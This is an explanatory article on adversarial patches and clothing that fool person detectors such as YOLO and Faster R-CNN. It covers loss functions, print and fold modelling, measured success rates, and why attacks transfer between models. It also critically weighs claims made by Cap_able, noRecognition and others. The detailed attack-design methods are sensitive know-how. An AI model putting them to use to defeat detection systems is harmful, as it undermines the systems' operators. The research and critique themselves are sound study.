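Lowering only the "person" probability tended to switch the label to another COCO category. In YOLOv2 the label probabilities add up to 100%, so whatever "person" loses goes to the other labels, while objectness stays high. For example, if a box has an objectness of 0.9 and the patch cuts "person" from 84% to 10%, the other 79 labels share 90%. If "dog" gets 60% of the total, its final score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the detector reports a dog. If the 90% is spread thinly, no label's score reaches 0.4 and the detector reports nothing.

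The patch that came to look like a teddy bear was one of those that lowered the product. That attack can succeed by reducing either factor, and here the search produced a pattern resembling an object with its own label.

The version of the attack most likely to swap labels was also the worst at removing the "person" label. The detector missed 22 of every 100 people with this version, compared with 13 with random noise and 74 with the objectness version. But attacking objectness gives an animal label less chance to appear. Thys and colleagues didn't count the replacement labels, so it is unclear how many of the 22 people received one.

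Most later work on clothing and patches has also aimed to hide people. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) defines the goal of physical attacks on person detection as hiding someone from surveillance cameras. An animal label falls short of that goal because the box still shows where the person is.

Recent methods try to remove the box as well. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, argue that if an attack lowers only the label score, the detector still places its boxes accurately and later steps can recover the person. Their patch simultaneously lowers the "person" confidence, pushes boxes off the body and disrupts non-maximum suppression. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, distinguish between patterns that draw the detector's response towards themselves, which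 produce spurious detections, and patterns that weaken its response to the person. A giraffe sweater is the first kind. The researchers prefer the second because they expect it to reduce confidence more steadily across video frames.

### Universal Physical Camouflage: choosing "dog" on purpose

One well-known attack did set out to give people animal labels. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, designed patterns for clothing and accessories that would work on any wearer, and chose "dog" and "bird" as the target labels. They attacked Faster R-CNN with white-box access, using versions of the detector trained on PASCAL VOC. They optimised the patterns on 200 pictures of people by minimising a sum of four terms:

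$$L=L_{\text{rpn}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{reg}}+L_{\text{tv}}$$

$L_{\text{rpn}}$ acts on the region proposals. It pushes their scores towards "background" and distorts their boxes, with more weight on the boxes that score highly. $L_{\text{cls}}$ acts on the labels of the regions that remain. With "dog" as the target, it is

$$L_{\text{cls}}=\mathbb{E}\big[C_{\text{person}}\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log C_{\text{dog}}\big]$$

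where $C$ is the probability the detector gives to a label. The left-hand part falls as "person" becomes less likely, and the right-hand part falls as "dog" becomes more likely. $L_{\text{reg}}$ pushes the final boxes away from the right position and shape. $L_{\text{tv}}$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the pattern smooth. The weights started at $\lambda_1$ = 10 and $\lambda_2$ = 0.1, so the label term counted for far more than the final box position.

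The search first attacks only the region proposals, for up to 100 rounds, to reduce the number of good ones. It then attacks the proposals, labels and boxes together until the pattern fools the detector on 95% of the training pictures or the search reaches 2,000 rounds. Huang and colleagues chose this order because changing the labels of an enormous number of proposals at once is impractical.

The order makes sense for removing the "person" label, but it partly works against producing a "dog" label. A region that the detector rejects as background never reaches the labelling stage, so it cannot be labelled "dog". The attack therefore has to leave at least one region, but few enough that it can relabel them all.

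A further rule kept each pattern close to a natural image so that it would pass as an ordinary print. Huang and colleagues report that people can connect the patterns with the target label even without this rule. Some "dog" labels may therefore be a response to something dog-like in the print, much like the giraffes in Cap_able's knitwear.

They tested the patterns on computer-generated people in 20 virtual scenes. Each scene had 18 cameras and three brightness levels, which gave 1,080 images for each arrangement of patterns. In the strongest arrangement, the patterns covered eight areas of the clothing and accessories. The table shows the share of images in which one version of Faster R-CNN still labelled the person correctly.

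| Pose | No pattern | Ordinary pictures as patterns | Attack on labels only | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Walking | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Sitting | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Ordinary pictures made almost no difference, so the effect doesn't come from busy clothing. Sitting people were harder to mislabel because their pose hid some of the patterns.

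Most of the drop came from the attack on labels alone, which lowered correct detection of standing people by 0.80. Adding the terms for proposals and box position lowered it by another 0.11. In Thys and colleagues' test, by contrast, attacking the label score barely beat noise. But Huang and colleagues covered much of the body instead of one square, attacked a different detector, and raised the score for "dog" as well as lowering the score for "person". Nobody has tested these differences one at a time. If the goal is "dog", attacking only labels might be the better choice, since it does nothing to turn regions into background.

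Huang and colleagues also put the patterns on volunteers, who walked towards a camera while changing posture. Faster R-CNN still detected them as people in 23% of the 3,693 frames, with rates from 15% to 34% depending on the scene. Some of the published frames show a volunteer in a box labelled "dog".

### Losing "person" and gaining "dog"

Huang and colleagues measured how often the detector correctly labelled camouflaged volunteers "person". It failed to do so in 77% of frames, which include volunteers labelled "dog", volunteers given another wrong label and volunteers the detector missed entirely. Neither the article nor its supplement reports how often "dog" appeared. The supplement has pictures of people attacked with "cat", "horse", "boat" and "car" as targets, but its tables, which break down the results by pose, brightness and defence, also count correct labels.

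Their experiments show that a detector can label a person in a camouflage pattern as a dog, and that such patterns usually remove the "person" label. At most 77% of the filmed frames could have had a "dog" label without a "person" label, but the experiments don't establish the true share, which could be far lower.

Huang and colleagues put patterns on two real cars, using an attack that accepted any wrong label. In the published examples, detectors labelled the cars "bird". An animal label therefore doesn't prove that an attacker succeeded in targeting that label.

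Other studies of people and clothing have similar gaps in their measures:

- *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) counts an attack as successful if the detector draws no box for the person, and as partly successful if the box covers less than half of the person. It has no separate category for a box with the wrong label.
- *InvisibiliTee* (2022) does separate missed people, bad boxes and wrong labels, but only in a set of 16 example images. The detector missed 12 people, drew a misleading or incomplete box for two and labelled one as a cake. It still found the last person, with lower confidence.

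The InvisibiliTee examples came from an attack meant to hide people, so they are weak evidence of what an attack aimed at the label "dog" would achieve. They do show how rare new labels can be when an attack isn't designed to produce them.

Chen and colleagues used a stricter measure in their test of printed stop signs, counting a targeted attack as successful only if the chosen label had the highest score of all the labels the detector reported for the sign. By that standard, they made Faster R-CNN label a stop sign as a person in 87% of indoor photographs taken from various distances and angles. A printed pattern can therefore reliably produce a chosen label, not just remove the correct one. But a stop sign is flat and rigid, and Chen and colleagues picked "person" partly because they considered it similar to a stop sign in size and shape. A standing adult and a dog are not similar in these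 ways.

In June 2026, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, drew the distinction explicitly. Their camouflage, meant for people watched from drones, succeeds in either of two ways. "Disappearance" means that the detector reports nothing with high confidence near the person. "Misidentification" means that a box overlaps the person but has a label other than "person". The attack lowers this loss:

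$$L_{\text{det}}=\max_i\big[\text{IoU}_i\cdot\mathbb{1}(c_i>\tau)\cdot\mathbb{1}(\text{label}_i=\text{person})\big]$$

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area shared by a box and the person's true box, divided by the total area the two cover. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. One indicator term equals 1 if the box's confidence $c_i$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$, and the other equals 1 if the box's label is "person". Otherwise, each equals 0. The loss is therefore zero whether the detector misses the person or labels them "dog", so the formula does not favour the "dog" label.

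Their results again combine the two outcomes, because the attack success rate is the share of cases in which the detector fails to detect the person, whatever it reports instead.

The required overlap can also greatly change the result. Yan and colleagues retested AdvTexture, an older pattern that covers the whole garment, on Faster R-CNN. Its success rate was 8% when a "person" box needed an overlap of only 0.01 to count as a detection, and 62% when it needed 0.5. In about half of all cases, the detector labelled something there "person" but placed the box badly, so the person was neither hidden nor labelled as an animal.

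### What newer detectors changed

Since YOLOv3, YOLO has scored each label separately, so lowering the "person" score no longer automatically raises the "dog" score. An attacker who wants an animal label has to raise its score deliberately or rely on a pattern that happens to resemble an animal.

YOLOv8, released in 2023, dropped the objectness score, so a box's confidence is now its highest label score. Lowering the objectness score, which worked best for Thys and colleagues, is therefore no longer possible in that form. An attacker who wants to hide someone has to lower the "person" score without letting any other label's score rise above the threshold. Getting the label "dog" still requires lowering "person" and raising "dog", but the attacker no longer has to keep a separate objectness score high.

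Yan and colleagues' results show that newer detectors are still vulnerable, at least to attacks that remove the label "person". They optimised one pattern on Faster R-CNN and another on YOLOv8, and tested both on computer-rendered people in many poses. The table gives the attack success rates on four of their eight detectors, with a required overlap of 0.1.

| Pattern optimised on | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 |
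|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93% | 40% | 66% | 56% |
| YOLOv8 | 54% | 25% | 67% | 14% |

Attackers with full access to the detector succeeded less often against YOLOv8 (67%) than against Faster R-CNN (93%). However, the pattern made for Faster R-CNN worked better on YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 than on the older YOLOv3, from 2018.

Older methods did much worse in the same tests. Yan and colleagues rebuilt Thys and colleagues' patch for each detector and tiled it over the whole body. It succeeded in 3% of cases on Faster R-CNN and 28% on YOLOv8, whereas the original hid 74% of people from YOLOv2. The comparison is probably unfair to the older method, because the rebuilt patches seem weaker than they could have been. The patch rebuilt for Faster R-CNN fooled YOLOv8 in 48% of cases, more than the one rebuilt for YOLOv8 itself.

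## Do patterned clothes work on people in front of real cameras?

Patterned clothes can hide a person from a detector in front of a real camera, but not reliably, and they work best on the detector they were designed to fool. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues printed a T-shirt that hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of video frames. Cap_able's knitwear is the best-known attempt to make detectors label wearers as animals instead of missing them, but its designers have published little about how often it succeeds.

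### What a pattern has to survive

In a digital attack, the detector receives exactly the pixel values the attacker chose. When the pattern is printed on a shirt, those values change. Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and the wearer's body creases the fabric and turns part of the pattern away from the camera. The pattern also covers fewer pixels at a distance, and its brightness changes in sun, shade or the light of a street lamp.

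Researchers prepare for this with a method called expectation over transformation. They simulate many versions of the same scene, with random changes in angle, size, brightness and blur, and look for the pattern that does best on average. Xu and colleagues started from $M$ video frames of people in T-shirts and solved

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x_i,\delta))\big]+\lambda\,g(\delta)$$

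Here $x_i$ is a frame, $\delta$ is the pattern, $t$ is a random set of changes and $f$ is the highest score of any "person" box in the result. The last term, $g$, keeps the pattern smooth, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $g$.

An invented example shows how averaging changes the choice of pattern. The numbers are the detector's scores for "person".

| View | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 0.05 | 0.30 |
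| Turned by 20° | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| In shade | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.35 |

An attacker who tested only the front view would pick A, but with a threshold of 0.4, A hides the wearer in one view and B in all three. The pattern with the lowest average isn't always the best, though. One that scored 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 would average 0.33 and beat B, even though it exposes the wearer in one view. The method also prepares a pattern only for the changes someone thought to simulate.

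The design also has to account for how colours print. A common method is a non-printability score, which penalises colours more the further they are from a set known to print well. Xu and colleagues found it hard to decide how much weight to give this penalty, so they instead measured how screen colours came out on fabric and used the printed colours in their simulation.

The smoothness term is usually total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

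$$g(\delta)=\sum_{i,j}\big(|\delta_{i+1,j}-\delta_{i,j}|+|\delta_{i,j+1}-\delta_{i,j}|\big)$$

This formula penalises fine detail much more than broad blotches, which suits a camera because cameras blur fine detail. If a woman 1.7 metres tall fills 400 pixels of the image height at 2 metres from the camera, a print 40 cm wide on her shirt spans about 94 pixels. At 7 metres she fills 114 pixels and the print spans only 27, so any detail smaller than about 1.5 cm merges with its surroundings.

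### Modelling a shirt that folds

Earlier simulations treated a pattern as if it were on a stiff board that could tilt, turn and shrink. That was adequate for the patch that Thys and colleagues tested on YOLOv2, since people held it up on cardboard. Cloth also stretches in one place and bunches up in another. Xu and colleagues described this with a thin plate spline, a formula for bending a flat image smoothly:

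$$\Delta(p)=a_0+a_1\phi+a_2\psi+\sum_{i}c_i\,U\big(\lVert \hat p_i-p\rVert\big),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r$$

The point $p$ has horizontal position $\phi$ and vertical position $\psi$, and $\Delta(p)$ is how far it moves in one direction. A second formula of the same form covers the other direction. The terms with $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern evenly. The sum adds local bending around control points $\hat p_i$. If every $c_i$ is zero, the formula does not model creases.

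To get realistic folds, the researchers filmed people walking in T-shirts printed with a checkerboard. The corners of the squares served as control points, and their movement between frames gave the values in the formula. The simulation could then bend any candidate pattern the way a real shirt had bent.

Modelling the folds made a large difference. Xu and colleagues compared their shirt with a version designed without the fold model and with Thys and colleagues' method, which they ran on the same training videos. The table shows the percentage of frames in which each attack succeeded.

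| Method | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, real shirt | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, real shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' patch | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| New pattern without fold model | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| New pattern with fold model | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

In the digital tests, an attack counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but still found a person in ordinary clothes in the same frame, which excluded frames where the detector was failing anyway. For the tests with real shirts, the researchers shot 24 new videos with a phone, some with people and places that were not in the training videos. The best shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 64% of frames indoors and 47% outdoors, where the light varies more.

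The 18% for the older patch is a rough control. That patch was designed to attack the same detector, so an ordinary busy print would probably have done no better, and most of the 57% is likely due to the new design.

### Where the T-shirt fails

The shirt worked well up to about 4 metres from the camera and within about 20° of facing it. At 30° the success rate fell sharply. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to parts of the pattern disappearing around the side of the body. Foreshortening alone can't explain it, because a flat print turned by 30° keeps 87% of its apparent width. Beyond 7 metres, the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

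Posture mattered for the same reason. With the camera 1 to 2 metres away and pointing straight at the wearer, the attack succeeded in 63% of frames while the wearer ran in place, 53% while crouching and 32% while sitting, which covers much of a shirt. Busy surroundings mattered less, with rates of 73% in an office, 65% in a car park and 54% at a crossroads.

These conditions are easier for the attack than those of many surveillance cameras, which often hang high up and film people from further away. The tests also used a detection threshold of 0.7, so a wearer whom YOLOv2 scored as 60% likely to be a person counted as undetected. At the threshold of 0.4 that Thys and colleagues used, that wearer would count as detected.

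The T-shirt was designed to hide its wearer from the detector, and nothing in the design favours animal labels. On YOLOv2 it lowered the highest "person" score, and on Faster R-CNN it pushed every box towards "background". The main results count the frames in which the detector missed the wearer, without separating out any in which it reported a dog or a zebra.

### Covering the whole body

Printing the pattern over the entire garment is an obvious remedy for a print that disappears when the wearer turns. But a tailor cuts cloth into pieces, and the camera sees a different part of each piece from every angle. AdvTexture, the 2022 pattern mentioned earlier, solved this with repetition. Its designers optimised a single tile so that its opposite edges join up, then repeated it across the cloth. If the tile is $H$ pixels high and $W$ wide, the colour at any point is

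$$\text{cloth}(u,v)=\tau(u\bmod H,\ v\bmod W)$$

The search takes random crops from this endlessly repeating pattern and adjusts it to lower their average "person" score. Any large enough piece of the cloth then contains the whole pattern, wherever it is cut. A dress made from it also shows the pattern to a camera behind the wearer, whereas a patch in the middle of a T-shirt can be seen well from only one direction.

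AdvTexture also aimed to hide people. The VFACamou retest showed that AdvTexture's success rate depends heavily on how much overlap a "person" box needs to count as a detection.

Such patterns are also garish, so they attract people's attention. AdvCaT, another hiding attack, from 2023, limited the search to blotches in a few colours that resemble ordinary military camouflage. Restricting a pattern to a familiar style weakens the attack because it leaves the attacker fewer options. AdvCaT's designers optimised the blotches on a three-dimensional model of a clothed body, which let them simulate the view from all sides, and tested the pattern against several detectors.

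UV-Attack, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, used a model of a moving body learned from video. Unlike a body model in a fixed pose, it covers people who climb stairs or wave. The model produces a UV map, which assigns every point on the body's surface a place on a flat sheet, much as an atlas maps the globe onto pages. The attacker can paint the sheet and have the model wrap it around the body in any pose, including poses that nobody filmed. The search for a pattern then averages over poses as well as angles and light.

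UV-Attack hid people from a detector in the R-CNN family in 92.7% of cases in video with varied poses, compared with 28.5% for an earlier camouflage attack. It succeeded in 49.5% of cases against YOLOv8, without access to that detector's parameters. The comparison with the earlier attack is better evidence of progress than the increase from 57% for the T-shirt to 92.7%, because it used the same test for both attacks. The T-shirt result involved a different detector, amount of cloth and set of scenes.

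MWN Lifestyle's *Artist's Digital Camouflage Shirt Can Fool AI Cameras* (2026) mentions a camouflage method, published in August, with an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors. Despite that average, the method could still work poorly on some of them, which matters to a wearer who doesn't know what software the camera uses.

### One frame is enough to be seen

All of these rates have a weakness as measures of protection. They count single images or frames, while a surveillance camera films a person for several seconds. Suppose the software analyses ten frames of a man walking past, and his shirt hides him in each with a probability of 57%. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding him in all ten would be

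$$0.57^{10}\approx 0.004$$

or 0.4%. With a rate of 92.7% per frame, it would be 47%. Real frames are not independent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so a detector tends to miss someone for a stretch and then find them for a stretch, and the true chance of staying hidden is higher than this calculation gives. Still, a shirt that works in most frames can fail on most walks.

How much this matters depends on what the operator does with the detections. A system that sends an alert after a single "person" box is harder to avoid than one that waits for a box in several consecutive frames.

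In a November 2025 study of "sequence-level" clothing, researchers simulated entire walks, with moving cloth, several camera positions and changing light, and lowered the detector's confidence over the full sequence instead of frame by frame. They made patterns in printable colours for shirts, trousers and hats, then printed the garments and reported that the clothes suppressed detection in indoor and outdoor recordings. They aimed to hide the wearer throughout a video, so an animal label would have been at best a side effect.

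The same arithmetic has the opposite result for animal labels, because someone who wants a screenshot of a person labelled "giraffe" needs only one good frame. If frames were independent, a garment that produces the label in 5% of them would have a 64% chance of producing it at least once in 20 frames. A striking picture or short clip is therefore weak evidence of how often a garment works.

### Cap_able's animal labels

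Didero and Conti's study of Cap_able's knitwear reports much less data than the T-shirt study. It describes four patterns, each of which led YOLO to react differently, but doesn't give the number of wearers, videos or frames, how often YOLO found an animal, a person or nothing, or which version of YOLO was used. It also reports seven garments but lists only six: two sweatshirts, one T-shirt and three pairs of trousers.

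Didero and Conti filmed people in real knitted clothes, indoors and outdoors, as they stood still, moved, talked and smiled. A knitting machine builds an image from stitches, with each stitch serving as a pixel. Adversarial images usually have too many pixels for the machine, or would be too large to wear if every pixel became a stitch. The pair therefore varied the yarn, the colours, the fineness of the knit, the size of the image and its place on the body, and kept what worked. The lighting and the shine of the yarn were decisive.

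They also compared the wearers with people who weren't wearing the garments. YOLO's boxes contained the faces of those people but not the faces of the people in the knitwear. This is a rough control, but without counts it can't show how large or consistent the effect was.

Cap_able must have used a confidence threshold of 30% or lower, since some animal labels had a confidence of only 30%. At the 70% threshold used in the T-shirt tests, Cap_able would probably have recorded fewer giraffe labels and more people whom the detector missed.

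Rachele Didero, Cap_able's founder, later gave a success rate of around 60%, close to the T-shirt's 57%, but without the number of trials behind it. If 12 of 20 trials had succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 36% to 81%; with 120 of 200, it would run from about 53% to 67%.

Didero told The Record that the clothes are meant to make the software identify "zebras, elephants, giraffes or dogs" and that the images hold the algorithm's attention. The garments contain hidden pictures of animals, so an animal label is plausible, but the software may simply be recognizing those pictures. To test this, one person could wear three sweaters of the same cut: a plain one, one with an ordinary photograph of a giraffe, and one with the adversarial pattern. If the photograph produced as many "giraffe" boxes as the pattern, the label would be a correct reading of a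 picture. If only the pattern removed the "person" box, it would have an effect that ordinary pictures of animals do not have.

### Is a face outside the box safe?

Didero and Conti's argument that a face outside YOLO's boxes is safe holds only if the system searches for faces solely inside "person" boxes. In such a system, a missing box protects the face as long as it is missing from every usable frame. A box labelled "giraffe" also protects the face, even if it contains the whole head, because the system would not search that box for a human face. Cap_able's criterion would then be stricter than necessary.

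Software that detects faces directly doesn't need those boxes. According to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), noRecognition, a clothing project from 2026, targets five person detectors, four face detectors and two models that turn a face into an embedding for comparison. An attacker who has beaten the five person detectors still has to deal with the other six models. The notes to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, an interview with the project's founder, also treat person detection and face recognition as different problems.

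Didero and Conti tested their garments only on YOLO, so their results cannot support the claim that the clothes prevent the collection of biometric data. Testing that claim would require running a face recognition system on the same footage and counting the matches.

A small trial by the Mozilla Foundation found a similar gap between two ways of detecting people. The reviewer walked past an Imou consumer security camera, first in ordinary clothes and then in garments from several brands. All the garments from AntiAI Clothing and all four products from Yelo Pomelo prevented the camera's "human detected" alert. The same garments failed against a program that estimates a person's pose. The review also covers Cap_able but gives no separate camera result for that brand.

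### The revival of 2026

Interest in these clothes surged in the summer of 2026. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* links this interest to growing unease about video surveillance, and quotes the Guardian's point that modern systems can follow individuals across cameras and search large amounts of footage.

The most ambitious project is noRecognition, by Bill Swearingen, a security professional from Kansas City. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports that Swearingen ran 31.7 million digital tests against 11 models. Swearingen considers fooling a single model a solved problem and is looking for one pattern that works on many. Most of the patterns are repeating tiles, for the same reason as AdvTexture's. Swearingen keeps the strongest ones off the internet so that camera makers can't train their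 models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them.

According to *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026), 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for T-shirts, hoodies and neck gaiters by 4 September, against a goal of $5,000. They did so without waiting for independent tests. Swearingen had extracted detection models from real cameras and tried several approaches that failed, including shirts covered in text or human faces, before settling on dense geometric patterns.

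The published results are modest given the number of tests. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports that the best result against a detector taken from a deployed camera was 148 misses in 240 trials, or 61.7%. The best result against YOLOv5 was 90%. Both figures come from simulations of printing and filming, with full access to the models, and no single pattern beat all 11 models.

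Parts of the method are better than in much academic work. As hamradio.my describes it, the project compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size, to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the body. It tests on people not used in the search, and reports the result for the worst camera angle instead of the best. Its threshold of 0.25 is also a much stricter test than the T-shirt study's 0.7. But the 148 misses appear to be a raw count, which would include misses that a black garment would also cause. The T-shirt did 17 percentage points worse against YOLOv2 on real fabric than in the digital test, so a similar loss here would not be surprising.

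In the project's best-known demonstration, on 7 August at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas, an old Toyota Yaris covered in one of the patterns drove past a camera made by Flock Safety. The company's products record passing vehicles for police and communities. According to the project, the camera stored the video but produced no alert. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* notes that this was one test on one camera, with no independent audit, raw logs or complete video. Tsui (2026), in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, treats the clothing patterns and car wraps as one line of work, but a car is an easier surface because it doesn't fold or change shape the way clothing does when a person moves.

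According to Centrum.cz, a vehicle without a box gets no entry in the database, so nobody can search for it later or connect it to other sightings. Similarly, if an operator searches stored footage for "person", someone recorded as a zebra won't come up in the results, just like someone the detector missed. But a guard watching the live picture would still see the box, and a zebra label on a city street would probably attract attention.

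Simon Weckert, an artist in Berlin, made a shirt called Digital Camouflage in the same year. 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* describes a demonstration in which a box labelled "PERSON" vanished whenever the reporter held the shirt in front of him and returned when he took it away. Repeatedly comparing the results with and without the shirt is a sensible control, though the test involved only one person and one camera. Holding the shirt flat also avoided most of the folds that make it difficult for patterns to work on clothing. The detector found nothing in the reporter's place, so this shirt also hid a person rather than changing his label. According to MWN Lifestyle, Weckert used an openly available version of YOLO, and the shirt does not necessarily defeat face recognition.

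None of these projects has published how often people are labeled as animals. noRecognition's stated aims are to remove the detection box around the wearer, move it, or make face recognition match the wearer to someone else. Cap_able remains the main source of giraffe and zebra labels.

### Security theatre or protest?

Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, fears that such clothes are "mostly security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safe without protecting them. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, argues that nobody should trust the technology without serious testing. Even if a pattern passes a test, it could still fail against the next version of the software.

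In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey developed CV Dazzle, a style of make-up and hair meant to defeat face detection. Assodigitale reports that Harvey now warns that those looks no longer work. The pattern on a $770 sweater can't be changed when a camera's owner updates its software, which can happen overnight. The results on YOLOv8 show that newer detectors can be fooled too, but a wearer usually can't find out which detector is in use or when it changes.

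The designers respond that concealment is only part of the purpose. Half of the results in Didero and Conti's study come under the heading "Awareness", and they describe the knitwear as a way to start a discussion about biometric cameras. Didero told The Record that the clothes give people the possibility "not to be recognized every moment". On a DEF CON slide quoted by rawveg, Swearingen objected that people in public never opted in to being recorded and can't opt out, which is the complaint behind all these projects.

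In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) presents the shirt mainly as an argument. It responds to a camera at Berlin's Kottbusser Tor whose software classifies the behaviour of passers-by as normal or suspicious. Weckert asks how much trust a system deserves if the public cannot test it and a piece of fabric can defeat it. Part of the proceeds goes to digital rights groups. Weckert calls the shirt an art project, according to Laughing Squid's *A Vividly Patterned Digital Camouflage Shirt Designed to Confuse AI Detection Systems*.

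Schneier quotes a commentator named Bell, who says that none of the products are "tried and tested", but that fashion is a visible sign of resistance even when the designs don't work perfectly.

The reply is reasonable, within limits. A protest does not need a 95% success rate, and a conspicuous pattern helps someone who wants to be noticed, though it is a drawback for someone trying to hide. Animal labels are of doubtful use for hiding, but they are especially suited to protest and may persuade people better than missed detections do. When a detector misses a person, the screen shows nothing unusual, whereas a box labelled "giraffe" around a woman in a sweater makes the error obvious to anyone.

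But the defence doesn't cover all the sellers' claims. Didero and Conti also write that the garments can prevent the detection of wearers' biometric data, and many buyers presumably want that protection. A demonstrator who wears such a sweater to make a statement loses nothing if it fails, but one who leaves their face uncovered because they trust the sweater could be identified.

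## Why does an attack built on one model fool another?

An attack built on one model can fool another because models trained for similar tasks on similar photographs rely on similar patterns. Researchers call this transfer. The attacker designs an altered image or printed pattern using a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and then uses it against a system they can't inspect. For example, a person wearing a sweater patterned to fool an unknown camera's recognition system depends on transfer.

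An attack that fools a model it was not built for may cause the same mistake the surrogate made or a different one. If the surrogate labels a man "zebra" and the camera's software labels him "umbrella", the attack has transferred, but it has not produced the same label.

### Any wrong label travels better than a chosen one

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured the two kinds of transfer separately. They took 100 photographs that five ImageNet classifiers all labelled correctly, attacked one classifier at a time, and tested the altered images on the other four. For the targeted attacks, they chose target labels far in meaning from the correct ones.

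| Goal of the attack | Success on the surrogate | Success on the other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 100% | 61–95% |
| The chosen label | 100% | 0–4% |

The changes were large, typically about 23 steps out of 255 per pixel value. Making them even larger didn't help the chosen label transfer.

The two rows come from different sets of images, but a test on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, allows a comparison on the same images. Of the targeted images built on the classifier VGG-16, 57% made Clarifai return labels unrelated to the picture, but only 2% led to labels close to the one Liu and colleagues had chosen. They judged closeness themselves, so the figures are approximate.

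An attack built on one model can fool another partly because the regions of images they label correctly can have similar edges. Each photograph sits in a region of similar images that a model labels correctly. An untargeted attack succeeds by moving the image anywhere outside that region, while a targeted attack must move it into the region of one particular label. Liu and colleagues mapped both kinds of region for a photograph of an anemone fish, on a flat slice through the space of possible images. The edges of the correct region lay close together for all five classifiers. Beyond those edges, the classifiers assigned different labels, even when they shared a basic design.

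The slice contained at most 21 of the 1,000 labels for any one classifier, so a search confined to it could not have reached most target labels. But the classifiers sometimes made the same error near the original photograph. In the direction that most quickly misled VGG-16, the three ResNet classifiers all switched first to "orange". This is only one slice for one photograph, but it is consistent with the success rates.

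### Boundaries that nearly coincide

If two models have nearly the same boundary between "person" and other labels, an image altered enough to land well past one boundary will usually be past the other too. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured this on small pictures of handwritten digits, using the overall size of the change to a picture as the distance. In the direction of an attack, the boundary of the correct label was on average 1.64 units away, and the boundaries of two neural networks were only 0.32 units apart. A change of about 2 units should therefore fool both networks in a typical case, and the attacks used changes of 5 units.

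This also explains why a safety margin helps. An attack that stops as soon as the surrogate's output changes may end up in the narrow gap between the two edges. Carlini and Wagner's setting $\kappa$ provides such a margin.

The number of directions in which an image can be changed to fool a model also matters, because two models with many such directions are likely to share some. For each digit, Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes at right angles to one another that all fooled the surrogate. For one pair of simple networks, they found about 44 on average, and about 25 of those also fooled the other network. For a pair of convolutional networks, the type long used for photographs, the numbers fell to 15 and 2.

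Measuring the distance to an edge requires access to both models. A quicker measure compares their gradients, the slopes that tell an attacker which way to change each pixel. Let $\hat g$ be the surrogate's gradient and $g$ the gradient of the model under attack. If the attacker makes a change of total size ε along $\hat g$, the other model's loss rises by roughly

$$\Delta\ell\approx\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert}=\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$$

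where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With full access to the model, the attacker would follow $g$ itself, and the cosine would be 1. If the cosine is 0.25, the borrowed attack does a quarter of the damage, and the attacker needs about four times the change to make up for it. If it is 0, the attack does nothing.

Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this relation and tested it on handwritten digits and on software that detects malicious Android apps. Attacks transferred better between models whose gradients were better aligned. Simple surrogates also worked better than complex ones, because a complex model's loss changes erratically when it is trained on a different sample of data. For the digits, surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well as those trained on all of it, so an attacker may need only a modest collection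 of similar examples.

These were small models, and the results do not fully apply to photographs. Liu and colleagues compared the gradients of their five ImageNet classifiers and found that the cosines were all close to 0. By the formula, hardly any attacks should have transferred, but most untargeted ones did. The formula assumes that the change to the image is small enough for the gradients to stay constant, whereas these attacks made large changes over 100 steps. The gradients at the original photograph are therefore probably a poor predictor of the final image.

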